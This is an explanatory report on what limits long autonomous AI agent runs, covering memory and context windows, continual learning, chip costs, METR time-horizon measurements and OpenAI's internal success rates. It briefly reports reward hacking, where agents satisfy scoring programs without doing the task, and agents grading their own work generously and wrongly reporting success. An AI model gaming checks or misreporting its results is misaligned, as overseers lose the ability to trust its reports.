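# Memory, continual learning and hardware as limits on long-running autonomous AI

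## What is a long autonomous run, and what could limit it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop to pursue a goal. It calls tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, reads the results, and calls more tools until it reaches the goal or someone stops it. By 2026 agents could run this way for days. In August of that year, a team of agents at the AI company Anthropic spent eleven days writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic said people had expected the job to take years.

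In a long autonomous run, an agent works continuously toward a single goal, and the work involves more information than the model can take into account at once. A run may last hours, days or, in principle, months. Researchers and engineers disagree about what keeps today's runs of days from extending to months. Much of the debate concerns three problems: agents lose track of what they have done, they don't improve at the job by doing it, and the chips they run on are scarce and expensive.

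### A ten-day run

Suppose a research group publishes a machine-learning paper reporting that a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate, but releases no code. Someone gives an agent the paper, a computer with a few graphics chips, and ten days to find out whether the result is correct.

Reproducing a paper's results is hard for an agent. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, counts a paper as reproduced when the agent gets results consistent with the published ones. The strongest agent tested, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers when their code, data and trained model were available. It reproduced 27% without the trained model and 12% without any code, where the best result by any agent was 15%. These rates apply to the models tested and will date quickly. Part of the difficulty is that papers leave out details of the work. *Training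 AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes them as a lossy compression of the research behind them. For example, a setting that took the researchers a month to find may not appear in the text.

The agent's central component is the model, which consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how input text turns into output text. Both input and output are split into tokens, chunks about the size of a short word. Training sets the weights. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and it normally doesn't change the weights. Companies freeze a model's weights when they release it, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them.

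A model is also stateless, meaning that each call starts from the same weights and only the text sent with it. Developers who use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through its programming interface therefore resend the whole conversation with every request by default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. They can also write Claude's earlier replies themselves, and the model will continue from them because it has no record of its own to check them against. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request, and the model's weights don't change.

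So the harness has to connect the steps of the run. It is the ordinary software around the model that runs its loop, gives it tools and manages what text it receives. On day one the harness assembles a first block of text containing standing instructions, a list of tools, the goal and the paper. In Anthropic's example session for Claude Code, its harness for programming work, the standing instructions take 4,200 tokens, notes from earlier sessions 680, and facts about the computer 280. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that requests an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the action, adds the output to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model, which then requests the next action. Ten days of work may consist of thousands of these cycles.

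Harnesses do this in different ways. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that harnesses contain many assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and warns that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

All the text for a call, including the model's reply, has to fit into the context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Morph's *Claude Context Window Size (2026)*, a vendor's guide, lists the limit for Claude Opus 5.5 as one million tokens. That is about a dozen novels by Transformer's rule of thumb.

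### Where the run can stall

Suppose each cycle adds 2,000 tokens and takes a minute. The window fills after 500 cycles, or a little over eight hours. Ten days of work at that pace would fill it almost 29 times, though the number would be lower if the run included long training jobs, during which the agent mostly waits. Each time the window fills, the harness has to remove text. It can replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction, or open a new session with an empty window and a file of notes.

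Either way, details are lost. Suppose the agent learned on day two, after four hours of failed training, that the paper's "batch size" is the number of images per chip, not the total. If the summary says only that training now works, the agent may spend another four hours working this out again on day six. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares the situation to a software project whose staff work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

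Real runs have gone wrong in this way. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes an agent that spent a few days rebuilding a published cosmology solver, which predicts the statistics of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma recommends, among other things, keeping a written list of failed approaches, because without one later sessions try them again. The first attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost their place and, according to Columbia DAPLab (2026), duplicated work. The agents succeeded after a switch to the platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues describe in *Prove2Me* (2026). It stores each theorem statement as a separate, permanent object outside any agent's context window, so an agent starting from nothing can look up and reuse earlier results.

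A model's accuracy and recall fall as its context window fills, and the decline can start well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls this effect "context rot". Engineers at Anthropic also found that some models start wrapping up their work too early as they approach the limit.

Better notes would fix much of this, but the agent on day eight would still have the weights it had on day one. A graduate student who spent a week on the same job would become a better experimenter. Suppose that on day one the agent tests its code at only one setting of the new method, gets a good number and moves on, missing a bug that this setting hides. A note can record the bug, but the habit of testing too narrowly is harder to write down, and on day eight the agent may test a different piece of code just as narrowly. Mishra-Sharma's agent similarly checked its solver for a while at only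 one combination of parameters. It also spent hours chasing bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day timeline of the Fermat run, includes a small example. At 5:51 on the last evening, an agent noticed that it had cancelled a mathematical operation from the wrong side of an equation, and corrected itself. The mistake resembles arguing that two numbers must be equal because their squares are. At 8:25 an agent found the same kind of mistake in its own review of another lemma, after a third party in the team had objected. Anthropic does not identify the agents, so two different ones may have made the mistakes, but they all ran on the same model and neither mistake changed its weights. Two errors in an evening prove little, and mathematicians repeat mistakes too. But a mathematician who has just caught such an error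 will probably watch for it for the rest of the night without needing a written reminder.

Researchers use the term in-context learning for improvement that comes from the text in the context window. Continual learning, a more ambitious goal, is lasting improvement from experience gained in use. Transformer likens today's models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, so he tattoos clues on his body. One of the main disputes in the field is whether a model with good enough notes would count as learning continually, or whether its weights have to change.

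Hardware can also limit a long run. The model is stateless, so every cycle feeds it the whole accumulated text again. With 2,000 tokens added per cycle, the first call carries 2,000 tokens and the 500th carries a million. Filling a one-million-token window once therefore takes a total input of 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500), or about 250 million tokens. Providers avoid much of the repeated calculation by storing intermediate results for the earlier text (the KV cache). The chip still has to hold those results and reread them for each new token, so late steps take more memory and time than early ones.

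AI agents are already expensive to run. The Fermat run produced about six billion tokens of output, enough to fill a million-token window six thousand times. The median OpenAI researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, and researchers at the 90th percentile spent $23,000, according to company estimates in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Ten days at those rates would cost $24,000 and $230,000. A researcher may run many agents at once, so neither total is the cost of a single run.

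A reproduction also needs chips for the experiment itself, to train the image classifier. Mishra-Sharma's example script reserves a graphics chip for 48 hours. Ten days would take five such reservations in a row, and on a shared cluster the agent may have to queue before each one, however good its memory is.

A run can also finish and still fail. Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents* that models tend to grade their own work generously, and on day ten the agent may wrongly report that the reproduction succeeded. Preventing this takes good judgement by the agent or a check by someone else, and more memory or more chips would not obviously provide either.

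### Three meanings of "long-running"

Osmani also complains, with reason, that people use "long-running" for quite different things.

A long run sometimes means a task that would take a skilled person a long time. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The agent's own running time can be very different. Groups with the right expertise had put months or years of researcher time into cosmology solvers like Mishra-Sharma's. The agent took a few days, though its solver was not accurate enough everywhere for production use.

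A long run sometimes means one that lasts a long time by the clock. An agent that watches a server for a month and raises the alarm twice has run for a month, even if none of its decisions would have taken a person more than a minute. Clock time is also easy to misread when agents work in teams. The Fermat proof took dozens of agents eleven days working in parallel, which does not mean that any one of them worked on a single task for eleven days.

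And sometimes they mean an agent that persists from one task to the next, building up notes about a user or a project. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, the software developer Holloran (2026) describes a modest case. Five times a day, a small computer starts a coding agent, which repairs failing tests, updates outside components and builds features that Holloran requested the night before. Holloran reviews the changes, and the next session starts from whatever has changed. The arrangement has lasted five months. But at five sessions a day, a typical session can hardly last more than a few hours, and much of the work is routine.

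The imagined reproduction is long in the first two senses. It would keep a capable person busy for days or weeks, and it takes ten days by the clock. It isn't long in the third sense, because nobody needs the agent to remember it once it ends. Osmani thinks that hard tasks mainly test the quality of the model, that long processes mainly test the harness, and that real systems mix all three kinds of length. An agent reported to have run for a week may therefore have done impressive reasoning or mostly waited between simple steps.

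### What a binding constraint is

An agent's binding constraint is the limit that, if loosened while everything else stayed the same, would most improve its results. An agent has many shortcomings at any given time, but most of them don't hold it back.

In a bakery with two bakers and one oven, shaped loaves are waiting because the oven is full. A third baker would only add to the waiting loaves, whereas a second oven would put more bread on sale. The oven is therefore the binding constraint, even if it is excellent and the bakers are slow. Once the bakery adds a second oven, the waiting loaves clear, both ovens stand empty between batches, and the bakers become the constraint.

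For an agent, the equivalent test is to keep the model, harness and budget the same, change one other thing, and measure how much further the run gets. This is difficult because the limits interact. A longer context window, for instance, eases the memory problem but increases the load on the chips. The answer can also differ from job to job. An agent that has the original code may spend most of its ten days waiting for training to finish, while one that has to rebuild the method from the paper may lose those days because it failed to write down its findings. There may also be no single binding constraint. If two limits are each enough to stop the run, removing only one will not get it any further.

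## How long can AI agents work without help today?

How long AI agents can work without help depends heavily on the kind of work. The best agents of 2026 succeed about half the time on well-specified, program-scored software tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day or longer. In everyday research at OpenAI, agents working alone in October 2026 finished slightly less than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

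### How METR estimates a time horizon

Most of the benchmark figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring a model's time horizon at a success rate of 50%.

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained and has a success criterion that a program can check. METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an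 expert's estimate or the time someone needed when testing the task.

METR then turns the model into an agent by putting it in a harness, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six independent times on every task in the main set. Staff check for reward hacks, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and rescore those runs.

METR now has a human time and a success rate for each task, and it fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, through them. *Think Fast* (2026), which applies the method to models answering without written reasoning, sets out the formula. Slightly rearranged, it is:

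success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate reaches 80% at the shorter length t = h × 4^(−1/β). The 50% and 80% horizons are two points on one fitted curve, and a model with a low β can have a long 50% horizon and a very short 80% one. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates to find how quickly the horizons double.

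The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Each task also has to be one coherent job, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. That makes the Fermat proof hard to place on this scale, because a team of agents divided the work.

### The update of November 2026

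By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. When a model solves almost all of them, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported an uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

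On November 20, METR published a newer suite and new estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the doubling time of horizons at about 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had found a doubling time of 196 days, about seven months, over the whole period since GPT-2, and about 4.3 months for models released since 2023. Horizons grow about tenfold in a year if they double every 3.6 months, compared with a little more than threefold if they double every seven.

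Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. Longer tasks deal with the ceiling, but paying several professionals to spend weeks on a test task is expensive, so the longest task lengths probably depend more on estimates than on measured times.

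### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The simplest theory of long tasks is that an agent makes a fatal mistake at a constant rate, much as a car might have the same chance of a puncture on every mile. If the rate is λ per hour of task length, the chance of getting through a task of length t is e^(−λt). The 50% horizon is then −ln 0.5 / λ and the 80% horizon is −ln 0.8 / λ. Dividing one by the other removes λ:

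80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

Under this theory, every model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, however good or bad the model is. We can check this against METR's published figures for both horizons. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), gives them for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives them for Claude Opus 4.5.

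| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failure were constant | Published 80% horizon | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

All three published 80% horizons are shorter than the theory predicts, and the one for Opus 4.5 is less than a third of the predicted length. These models fail more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than they would with a constant failure rate.

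If GPT-5 failed at a constant rate, it would complete about 9% of eight-hour tasks, whereas the logistic curve through its two published horizons gives 26%. For a 40-hour task, the constant rate gives about one success in 190,000 attempts and the logistic curve about one in eleven. Neither 40-hour figure is a forecast, because 40 hours is far beyond what these horizons can support. But the argument that small errors must compound until a week's work becomes hopeless depends on a constant failure rate, which doesn't fit the published pairs of horizons.

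One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Once the code runs and the tests pass, there may be fewer ways left to go badly wrong. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent faces 100 easy tasks, on which it has a 5% chance of failing in each hour, and 100 hard ones, on which the chance is 50%. In the first hour, 27.5% of its runs fail. In the second, about 21% of the surviving runs fail, and in the third, about 15%. The rate falls because most runs on hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly easy ones, even though the agent is no more reliable on either kind of task.

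METR's own results show that differences in difficulty account for at least part of the pattern. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. But after succeeding once on a task, it would succeed on a second try about 83% of the time, because most successes come from tasks it always solves.

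Repeated runs are also the way to separate the two explanations. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data published in November, argues that a time-horizon curve cannot reveal how the risk of failure changes during a task, because different mixtures of difficulty can produce the same curve. Running the same task several times keeps its difficulty fixed. The paper applies this method to METR's two public datasets, one of 41,629 runs on 170 tasks and the other of 24,008 runs on 228 tasks. Its conclusions depend on several assumptions, including that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. That assumption could easily be wrong, because a ten-minute task has less room for unexpected problems than a ten-hour one.

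Other data may not settle the shape of the curve either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares exponential decay, which a constant failure rate produces, with METR's logistic curve on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves give almost identical rankings of the models and similar horizons.

### How firm are METR's numbers?

Some of the gap between the two horizons may come from the fitting. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, and all three pairs in the table predate the correction. The logistic formula also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. In this fit, difficulty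 for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range.

A model therefore needs only a fairly small improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but a much larger improvement to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The published 80% horizons of 20 to 27 minutes all fall inside the flat stretch, where a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in task length, so the exact ratios in the table deserve little weight. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is so far below 0.32 that a moderate error would not make it consistent with the constant-rate theory, but three models are a small sample.

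The human times are uncertain too. METR treats each one as exactly known and averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested other assumptions in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29. Counting the failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because averaging only the successes underestimates the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of ten hours could really be about four hours or 23 hours.

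The doubling time is much more stable, and changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the growth from one model to the next unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would distort it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest, and the true trend would differ from the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

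None of these re-analyses deals with the choice of tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay published by Transformer, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its original tasks differed from real work. A program can score all of them, none involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. A long run in a real organisation may have all of these difficulties at once. Witkin also argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark. That seems too strong, since the same tasks do at least show that newer models are much better than older ones, but it is a fair warning against reading the horizon as a forecast of what agents can do at work.

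### What happens in real research

OpenAI has published results for the work its researchers give to coding agents, and describes its method in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Despite these large gains, agents in October still failed about two times in three on the longer tasks.

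Agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. A monitoring job may take a long time but involve little work, like that of the server-watching agent described earlier.

The September report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention, so its success rates can't be compared directly with the November rates for agents working alone. It also says that OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate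 on much shorter tasks, because a system can complete some long tasks and still fail at many shorter ones.

Researchers also gave agents more high-level work and longer tasks over 2026. If the later tasks were harder than earlier ones of the same length, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved. But researchers may also have learned which jobs agents do well and delegated more of those, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. OpenAI's records can't avoid it, but they cover work that somebody wanted done.

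### Why the two pictures differ

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that records like OpenAI's show that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, Naam estimates that METR's method would give 80% horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

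The 16-minute figure is adjusted upward from the one calculated directly from OpenAI's data. Agents sometimes fail because researchers gave them ambiguous or impossible tasks, or because their tools broke. Naam raises the success rates to allow for these failures, which are little evidence of the agent's ability, and reports that the adjustments don't change the overall conclusions much.

A large part of the gap comes from whose working time each side counts. Suppose a data-loading bug would take a new contractor five hours to fix and the researcher who wrote the code half an hour. METR would count this as a five-hour task because it times people who come to the work with little or no background. A record of real work might count it as a half-hour task. An agent that can fix the bug would then look ten times more capable on METR's scale than on the other. Naam acknowledges this effect and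 cites an estimate that it could be as large as tenfold. If it is tenfold, the remaining gaps are about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google. Messier tasks and stricter judges could account for much of what remains. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. But OpenAI's September report describes task length only as the time a human would take, so outsiders can't tell how much of the tenfold correction applies.

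Naam's choice of an 80% success rate also makes the gap sensitive to small errors. OpenAI's published rates are enough to draw a rough curve. The table below places each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fits METR's formula to the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
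| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% horizons are only rough estimates because they lie far below the range of the data. The October value matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because Naam's figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't.

Suppose that 10% of the tasks were impossible as stated. An agent that completes 72% of all tasks would then be completing 80% of the possible ones. On the October curve, success reaches 72% at about 32 minutes, so this correction doubles the 80% horizon but lengthens the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete no more than 80% of all tasks. METR repairs or removes broken tasks, but a company's daily work contains plenty of them.

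The benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is also uncertain, because it is estimated from a general capability score, not measured on METR's tasks. The estimate for OpenAI is nearly nine hours. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Using that figure reduces the gap with OpenAI from 33-fold to fifteenfold, but it comes from an older model made by a different company.

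Naam also claims that real-world progress is far slower than forecast, based on the growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. The rough curve also shows that this horizon barely moved. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold between March and October, doubling about every five months, which is not very far from METR's trend. Similarly, on METR's own tasks in 2025, the 50% horizon tripled between o3 and Opus 4.5 while the 80% horizon rose only from 20 minutes to 27. Within months it had reached four hours with Mythos Preview. A few flat months at 80% are therefore weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

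Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents do unaided in ordinary research, but the multiples of 33 and 41 are much less certain. Comparing dates may be more useful. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on the company's real work, about the same as GPT-5 had on METR's tasks fourteen months earlier.

### Why did the run fail?

Neither METR's horizons nor OpenAI's success rates show why a run failed. In the earlier example of a ten-day reproduction of a machine-learning paper, one agent may fail because a summary dropped what it had learned about the batch size, another because it tested its code at only one setting, and a third because it spent most of its time waiting for chips. These would all count as the same failure in a success rate. The intervention figures also leave out the cause, since a researcher who reminds an agent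 of a forgotten instruction and one who stops it from following a bad plan are each recorded as intervening once.

METR's method also hides some of the possible causes. Its staff check that each model had enough tokens, so a shortage of computing budget should rarely affect the measured horizon. Its tasks are also self-contained, so an agent never needs to remember last month's experiments or learn how a particular team works. OpenAI's tasks can involve all of this, but its results by type of work only narrow down the causes without identifying one. The success rate was 25% for writing serving code and 79% for watching a training run. These tasks differ in the knowledge they need, the number of decisions they involve and how soon a mistake becomes visible, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

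Finding the cause requires reading the records of the failed runs or testing for a binding constraint on the same tasks, for example by changing only the agent's notes or its token budget.

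## Why might memory, learning and hardware have to improve together?

Some researchers think that progress on only one of memory, learning and hardware won't get agents from runs of days to runs of months.

### The joint argument

Set out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A run of several months produces far more information than a context window can hold, so the agent needs persistent memory.
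2. The run also throws up problems that the model's training did not prepare it for, so the agent has to learn from experience as it works.
3. Every step uses chips, so the run needs inference hardware that is fast, plentiful and cheap enough to last for months.
4. Today's agents fall well short of what such a run needs in memory, in learning and in hardware.
5. Extra supply of one cannot make up for a serious shortage of another.

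Conclusion: no single advance will extend runs from days to months. Memory, learning and hardware all have to improve.

If agents lack sufficient memory, continual learning and hardware, and none can substitute for another, then all three have to improve, because better memory alone would still leave two shortages that could each stop a run. The improvements don't have to arrive at the same time, though, and one advance might still extend a ten-day run to twenty days.

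Long-running agents need persistent memory mostly because they produce more text than their context windows can hold. At the earlier example's pace of 2,000 tokens a minute, a 90-day run produces about 260 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 260 times. How much of this the agent will need again has to be determined empirically, and for some jobs it may be only a few pages.

The other premises are empirical too. An agent that watches a server for three months may have almost nothing to learn, while one that runs a research project may have a great deal. Every step uses chips, but whether that costs too much depends on prices and on what the work is worth. The claim that agents now fall short in memory, learning and hardware could be out of date within months. If memory is already good enough for some job, only learning and hardware have to improve for it.

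Most of the dispute is about premise 5, that strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another. If that premise is false, an agent that learns poorly could still get through a months-long run by keeping excellent notes, and one with poor notes could do so with enormous computing power.

### Who holds a version of it?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and recently moved from running it to chairing it, has repeatedly listed in 2026 what AI systems still lack. In January, he named continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). In February, he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). He was firmest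 in an April interview, where he called continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory unsolved, added the need for more consistent systems, and said "all of these are going to be required for AGI" (Y Combinator, *Demis Hassabis*).

Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He wants an AGI to be capable of inventing a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, but an agent could work usefully for months without doing either. A requirement for AGI may therefore not apply to a long run.

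Between January and October, the latest date in Hassabis's estimate for human-level AI moved from 2036 to 2029. In January he estimated five to ten years, and in February five to eight. In June he said 2030, give or take a year, in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. In October he said two to three years, in a magazine interview that Mint reprinted. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes part of the change to progress with agents.

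Hassabis's list of missing pieces changed much less than his timeline. He may now expect the same pieces to arrive sooner, or he may think fewer of them need a breakthrough. In January he leaned towards thinking that one or two big innovations were still necessary, but by April he put the chance at about 50-50, the alternative being that existing techniques scale up with smaller improvements. These were remarks in conversation, so the shift may mean little. But his view does differ from the argument that memory, learning and hardware have to improve together. Even if AGI requires every item on the list, one line of progress, such as larger models trained in the current way, might supply them all.

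Hassabis discusses hardware separately in his interviews. When the host of the podcast 20VC asked about the biggest bottlenecks, he named computing power first, according to a transcript published by Versolexis. He said that developing larger models requires it and that researchers need it to test new ideas at a realistic scale. He also told Y Combinator that inference, or running the models, may never be essentially free because people will use as much as they can get. He expected the supply of chips to keep inference rationed for at least the next few decades.

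*Continual Learning in Transition*, an August 2026 survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, describes three places where an agent can keep what it has learned. The context window is the fastest to use, but its contents soon disappear. External memory is easy to write to, but the agent has to search it. The weights give the most stable recall but are the hardest to change. According to the survey, each suits information that the agent needs over a different span of time, so none can substitute for another.

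The survey concludes from this that long-horizon capability rarely comes from improving one part of the system. Over a long run, an agent has to keep compressing and discarding its memories. Once both the context window and the external store reach their limits, the agent depends more on the model itself, so memory, the timing of updates and the model's design all have to change. The survey supports this conclusion with reasoning and reports no experiment that compares one improvement with several. It also says that changing only the model or only the harness can still bring sizable gains at present. It hardly discusses chips, except as part of the resources needed to update weights or search a store.

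### A real ten-day reproduction

In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, a September 2026 paper from the software company Salesforce, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues ask what goes wrong when a run outlasts the context window, the computer process, the time between human check-ins, and the time before some component fails. They derive seven bottlenecks from these four mismatches, the amount of work and the lack of supervision.

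| Bottleneck | Why a long run meets it | How their agent handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Nobody is there to start the next step | A clock starts the agent at intervals |
| Horizon | No context window holds the whole record | Each level of the system works from a short summary of the level below |
| State | Every session ends | Everything the agent needs later goes into files |
| Resilience | Components fail along the way | Monitors detect failures and restart the work |
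| Delegation | One process cannot do all the work | Worker agents receive written briefs and return evidence |
| Correctness | Nobody checks each step, so errors compound | The agent fixes its success criteria in advance, and a separate agent reviews the plan and the evidence |
| Cost | Spending on the best model grows with the length of the run | Cheaper models try first, and a better one takes over after repeated failure |

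They then tested the design on a real version of the job imagined earlier in this report, a ten-day reproduction of a machine-learning paper. The paper was about models that learn from their own attempts at a task, some of which come from an older version of the model. It reported that training collapses if those attempts are too old, unless researchers apply a mathematical correction. The agent had to reproduce this result at two model sizes.

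It succeeded. Training collapsed at both sizes without the correction and stayed stable with it. Over the ten days, the clock started the main agent 211 times. In each run, which Nijkamp and colleagues call a tick, the agent read its files, decided what to do, wrote the files back and stopped. It lost its context 47 times, or about once every four or five ticks, and resumed from the files each time. It referred 25 matters to the person in charge, who checked in once a day. The project used the equivalent of about nine graphics chips running day and night, or 2,215 hours of chip time out of an allowance of 3,000.

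The agent's behaviour changed during the run even though its weights did not. Early on, a worker agent that was supposed to watch a training job stopped before the job had finished, which could leave expensive chips idle until the next tick. The main agent added a rule against this to every worker's instructions. When the mistake happened again, the rule became part of the harness. The harness then blocked any worker from stopping while its job was running, and the mistake did not recur.

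Nijkamp and colleagues call this accumulation rather than learning, and argue that an agent has to run continually without forgetting before it can learn continually. On that view, memory would come first and learning later, whereas the joint argument is only that both are needed. Among their seven bottlenecks, horizon and state are memory problems and cost covers the price of inference, but none is a lack of learning. Autonomy, delegation and correctness don't fall under memory, learning or hardware, which suggests that the joint argument may leave out something important.

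The run is good evidence that written records can support an agent through ten days of difficult work, and Nijkamp and colleagues describe it as an existence proof. Because they ran only one campaign and did not repeat it with any part removed, it is weak evidence about which parts of the design were necessary.

None of these three accounts makes the full case that memory, learning and hardware have to improve together. Hassabis treats computing power as a separate bottleneck, Hou and colleagues barely discuss hardware, and Nijkamp and colleagues include it as a budget but do without weight updates. The best available reason to rank hardware alongside memory and learning is that the three affect each other.

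### How each one affects the others

Longer contexts need more chip memory, because the KV cache grows with them. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, observe that a longer context improves a model's answers but increases its demand for computation and memory. Agents make this worse because the output of their tools piles up quickly. *MemExplorer* (2026), a study of chip design for agents, finds that the KV cache alone can exceed 50 gigabytes for some models and settings. On the same chips, then, giving every agent a longer context means running fewer agents at once. (A later section works through the chip arithmetic.)

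An agent can save space in its context by keeping most of its records in files and loading only the relevant ones, but it has to find them. Hassabis told Y Combinator that even if a system could store everything perfectly, finding what matters for the decision at hand would still take significant resources. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) treats memory as something to budget. The length of the context, the number of items fetched in each search and the frequency of summarising all affect cost and delay, and bad choices can also make the agent's work worse.

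The work of reading stored notes adds up over a long run. An agent that loads twenty 500-token notes before every step would read 10,000 tokens a step, or 50 million over 5,000 steps, even if most of the notes are irrelevant. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) calls memory infrastructure a central efficiency bottleneck for agents on long tasks.

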